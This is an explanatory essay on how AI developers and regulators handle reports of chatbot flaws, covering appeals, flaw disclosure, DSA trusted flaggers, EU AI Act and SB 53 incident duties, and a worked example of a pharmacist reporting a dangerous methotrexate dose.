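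Written reasons stop a company from changing a model because an executive is frightened and inventing a better explanation later. The reasons need to include a date, the evidence, and the alternatives that the company rejected. "To improve safety" is too vague, because it would fit almost any restriction. Frank reasons carry a legal risk, since a memo that admits a fault may be used in a lawsuit. Regulators can reduce that risk a little. The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A court could still draw its own conclusions from the facts in the report.

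When a company publishes changes to a model, users who get worse answers than before can learn about a new restriction and object to it. But a detailed notice also helps people who want to get around a filter, so for most restrictions the company could publish the subject, date and reason, and withhold the exact trigger. It should also leave out trivial edits, so that users don't have to search for the important notices among hundreds that don't affect them.

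An expiry date stops a temporary restriction from staying in force through inertia. Without one, ChatGPT's block on Brian Hood's name lasted at least a year and a half. A company that imposes 100 temporary restrictions a year will have 100 in force after the first year if none expires. If each expires after 14 days, it will have about four in force at any time (100 × 14 / 365), plus any it has deliberately decided to keep. A restriction people still need could lapse because the engineer responsible is on holiday, so the company can warn the people in charge a few days ahead and allow one extension, for which a more senior person has to give written reasons. Unlimited extensions would again let restrictions stay in force through inertia.

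Appeals matter because the reporter has already been heard and the people who lose something from the change have not. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, is a useful model. A platform that removes a post must normally tell the person who posted it why. On all but the smallest platforms, that person has six months to appeal to the company, as does anyone whose complaint the platform rejected.

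Giving chatbot users the same right is harder, because no particular person's post has disappeared. A filter on dosage questions affects everyone who might ask one. The company could put a link in the refusal itself, so that anyone refused can say what they needed. Many of the messages would be angry or irrelevant, and some would come from people trying to learn how the filter works. Somebody who did not impose the restriction would have to read at least a fair sample of them, which is expensive. But without these messages, the company would hear only from people who want models to do less.

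### Naming the person behind a change

If a company disclosed who prompted each change, users could see whether it listened mostly to investors, politicians and friends of its executives. Disclosure would also expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous. A contractor may lose work for embarrassing a client, and the women who protested publicly about Grok's pictures received more abuse. Some people would stop reporting, probably those with the least protection.

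The DSA handles a similar conflict by having platforms tell the person who posted something who complained about it only if this is strictly necessary. For example, someone accused of infringing a trademark has to know who claims to own it, but nobody needs the complainant's name to judge whether a picture shows child abuse. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in September 2026, the platform itself also shouldn't require people to identify themselves unless it needs to know who they are, for instance to assess the notice or prevent misuse, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*.

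This test works well for AI models. If a prompt makes a model recommend a dangerous dose whenever anyone tries it, the evidence doesn't depend on who found it. If a nurse says that a patient followed the chatbot's advice and collapsed, the company has to rely partly on the nurse's word, so it needs to know who the nurse is, though the public doesn't. Anonymity makes it harder to detect a competitor who sends misleading reports, but a company can limit the damage by restricting a model on an anonymous report only after its own testers have reproduced the fault.

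Users who worry about favouritism need to know what kind of person prompted the change and what that person stood to gain, but rarely the person's name. A notice could describe the person as "a hospital pharmacist" or the source as "a company that sells a competing model", though a narrow enough description can still identify someone. An auditor who sees the names in confidence could instead publish overall figures, such as the share of changes that followed reports from investors, officials, journalists and ordinary users. Public officials who use their position to demand a change have a much weaker claim to anonymity, because the public is entitled to judge how they use that position.

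An organisation can also answer for a report from someone who wants to stay anonymous. Some European hotlines check complaints from the public and send the valid ones to platforms under the hotline's own name. The person who complained stays anonymous, and the platform still knows whom to hold responsible if the reports are careless.

### A clearing house for AI flaws

In 2025, a group of 34 researchers proposed a system for handling reports across the AI industry. Longpre and Appel summarise its three parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

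The first is a standard report. It identifies the system, gives the times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy the flaw violates, and adds tags that help the recipient prioritize. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce it. Reporters would then be much easier to hold to their claims, because a tester can check a statement like "it failed in 6 of 200 attempts."

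The researchers also want legal protection for people who look for flaws. Many companies' terms forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which outsiders may need to test a model properly. Under the proposed "safe harbor", a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its rules for testing. According to Stanford HAI, the safe harbor would also protect researchers from punitive account bans. Companies would also let people report anonymously and stay in contact while engineers reproduce and fix the flaw, which is hard to do through an ordinary email address.

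The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A flaw in one model often exists in others, but a reporter may know of only one company to tell. The Center would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including developers, the sites that host models, the makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of that delay and handle companies' requests for more time. A company could no longer keep a report quiet indefinitely, but the Center could not make it fix anything.

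The researchers' form, FLARE-AI, does part of this job. But it keeps no central store of reports and lets the reporter choose who gets them, so it can't set deadlines or detect that a company never replied. Longpre and colleagues have a good reason to avoid a central store, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

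The whole scheme is voluntary. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the 2025 proposal also urges governments buying AI systems to prioritize those that outsiders have evaluated. That would give companies a financial reason to let outsiders test their models, though not necessarily to act on the findings.

### Trusted flaggers

Article 22 of the DSA lets national regulators accredit organisations as trusted flaggers for particular kinds of illegal content. Platforms must deal with these organisations' notices first and without undue delay. To qualify, an organisation must have expertise, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively, according to *Trusted flaggers*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026)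 reports that by 6 November 2026, regulators had accredited 90 organisations in 22 countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms.

A trusted flagger can't order a platform to remove anything, because the platform still has to decide whether the content is illegal. In return for priority, the flagger must publish a yearly report on its work. A platform that receives a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices from one flagger must tell the regulator, which can suspend or revoke the flagger's status (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). This is a better arrangement than Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which Meta decides who belongs. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a study for the European Commission that found 47 voluntary schemes for flaggers, 31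 of them run by platforms. The people running the schemes often chose members by reputation.

Legal priority hasn't solved the practical problems. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours over six or seven months getting accredited. Another had no budget for the work. Meta's form accepted 20 web addresses at a time, and a different platform sent a link that accepted 10 and expired after an hour. Platforms are supposed to tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided, but one interviewee said that platforms sometimes asked for the same information again and then stopped replying. Another had reported content as illegal under specific laws, and the platform replied that it didn't violate its terms, without addressing whether it was illegal.

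Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview any platforms. Many of the flaggers were new to the role, so some of this may improve. Their finding that accreditation takes money and legal skill is more worrying, because it means some causes will have a flagger and others won't. A scheme that makes reporters accountable can therefore make them less representative, since small groups that can't afford the paperwork drop out.

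A dispute about Frontex, the EU's border agency, concerns the difference between influence and authority. On 27 October 2026, the European Commission proposed that Frontex should monitor social media for people-smuggling and apply to become a trusted flagger. Under the proposal, Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content. The Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May, say that bodies that can issue such orders should not be trusted flaggers, because platforms may mistake a notice for an order. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the Commission to withdraw the proposed powers.

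The Commission says that its proposal respects the distinction, and Frontex would have to ask someone else for an order. But a platform that expects a refusal to lead to an order will probably comply regardless of the evidence. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is planned for the second half of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026).

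Trusted flaggers can do little about most chatbots. A flagger could report an illegal image that Grok posted on X. But a wrong dose that ChatGPT gives in a private conversation isn't a post on a platform, and usually isn't illegal content either.

### Duties to report to a regulator

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents involving that system to the authorities. The definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A dangerous answer that nobody followed would not normally count.

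It is unclear when this duty begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which Legal 500 doesn't mention in describing the postponement. But the article can have little effect before anyone has to treat a system as high-risk, and Pinsent Masons include incident reporting among the high-risk duties.

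A separate duty, in Article 55, matters more for the models behind ChatGPT or Grok. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the AI Office can now compel companies to produce information, inspect them, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can therefore demand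 reasons and impose consequences, but it does so for the public, and neither article of the Act entitles the person who noticed the problem to anything.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give members of the public, as well as developers of the most advanced models, a way to report a "critical safety incident". A report must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

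The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, so one patient's overdose would almost certainly fall outside it. LawAI also says that it is unclear what the reports will lead to, and that outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reported. Starting in 2027, the Office will publish its own report on these incidents, giving outsiders their first chance to see what the system has produced.

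| Scheme | Position in early December 2026 | Priority for the reporter | Reply | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 disclosure proposal | Voluntary and partly built, as FLARE-AI | No guarantee, though tags help recipients to rank reports | Intended, but companies would have to agree | None, apart from protection against lawsuits and bans |
| DSA, Article 22 | In force, with guidelines still in draft at last report | Yes, for accredited organisations | Required, but not always given | An appeal, but no power to order removal |
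| AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | No | No | None for the reporter, though authorities may act |
| California's SB 53 | In force, with the first public report due in 2027 | No | None promised | None |

None of these schemes would guarantee an answer to a pharmacist who reports a dangerous dose. For that she still depends on the developer.

### A pharmacist's report from start to finish

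Suppose a hospital pharmacist finds that a chatbot sometimes tells people with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Patients take this drug for arthritis once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. She sends the developer the full conversation and a page from a prescribing guide. She asks it to correct the answer and to stop the chatbot from discussing doses of any medicine. She also mentions that she is a paid adviser to a drug information software company, which would gain customers from such a ban.

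A staff member replies that morning with a reference number and the name of the team responsible. Testers who haven't seen the pharmacist's name run her question 200 times on the public website, and 11 of the replies recommend a daily dose. The possible harm is irreversible and the fault seems real, so the report passes the threshold for acting before the investigation is complete. By evening, the developer has blocked questions about methotrexate doses for 14 days. It doesn't block questions about other medicines, because it has no evidence about them. Users who ask about methotrexate doses see a short explanation, advice to call a pharmacist, the date the block will end, and a link for telling the developer what they needed.

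The block doesn't help people who already have the wrong answer, so the developer searches recent conversations for that answer and warns the users it can identify. An automated search for one specific error intrudes on users' privacy, but only slightly compared with the danger. If the developer learns that someone in the EU has died after following the advice, it probably has to tell the AI Office too.

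During the first week, a second team independently reproduces the fault and measures it. The chatbot has about 20,000 conversations a month about methotrexate doses. In a random sample of 2,000, the team finds 12 dangerous replies, which suggests about 120 a month, or between 60 and 210 allowing for sampling error. Eleven of the 12 came from the 200 sampled conversations in which someone asked how many tablets to take a day.

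| Choice after 14 days | Conversations restricted each month | Dangerous replies left each month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the block | 20,000 | About 0 |
| Narrow it to questions about tablets per day | 2,000 | About 10 |
| Lift it | 0 | About 120 |

The narrow block restricts about 18 conversations for each dangerous reply it prevents. Keeping the full block would restrict another 18,000 conversations to prevent about 10 more dangerous replies, or 1,800 for each. The estimate of 10 is based on one reply in the sample, so it could easily be several times too low. But even if the true number were 50, that would still be 360 more conversations restricted for each additional reply prevented.

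Meanwhile, 300 users have followed the link. The developer counts each person once and asks a patients' association to find 20 more who take the drug but didn't write in. Many of them had wanted to know what to do about a missed dose at the weekend, when their clinic was closed, and a few say they guessed. A cancer patient explains that doctors sometimes prescribe methotrexate on a different schedule, so a blanket warning to take it once a week would have frightened him.

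Because of these replies, the chatbot will no longer refuse questions about tablets per day but will give a fixed answer checked by a panel of pharmacists. The answer says that people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week and never daily, and that cancer patients should follow their hospital's schedule. The team tries 3,000 rewordings of the question and gets no dangerous replies, so the true rate of dangerous replies to such questions is probably below 0.1%. On the fourteenth day, a manager who had no part in the original decision approves the fixed answer, lifts the rest of the block, and orders further sampling of the other conversations.

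If the wrong answers had been spread evenly across all questions about the drug, the manager would have had good reason to keep the block until engineers had retrained the model. If the second team had found that the first had misread the replies, the developer should have lifted the block that day without waiting for the fortnight to end.

The developer publishes the dates, the measurements and its reasons. It says that the report came from a hospital pharmacist who advises a seller of drug information software, but doesn't name her. It writes to her separately that she was right about methotrexate, but that it won't ban all discussion of doses, because her evidence concerned only that drug and a ban would affect everyone who asks about others. She and any user can appeal.

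A month later, a nurse complains that the fixed answer also appears when she asks what to do for a patient who has already taken too many tablets in a day. She needed emergency advice and got a reminder about the weekly schedule. The developer reruns her question that afternoon.
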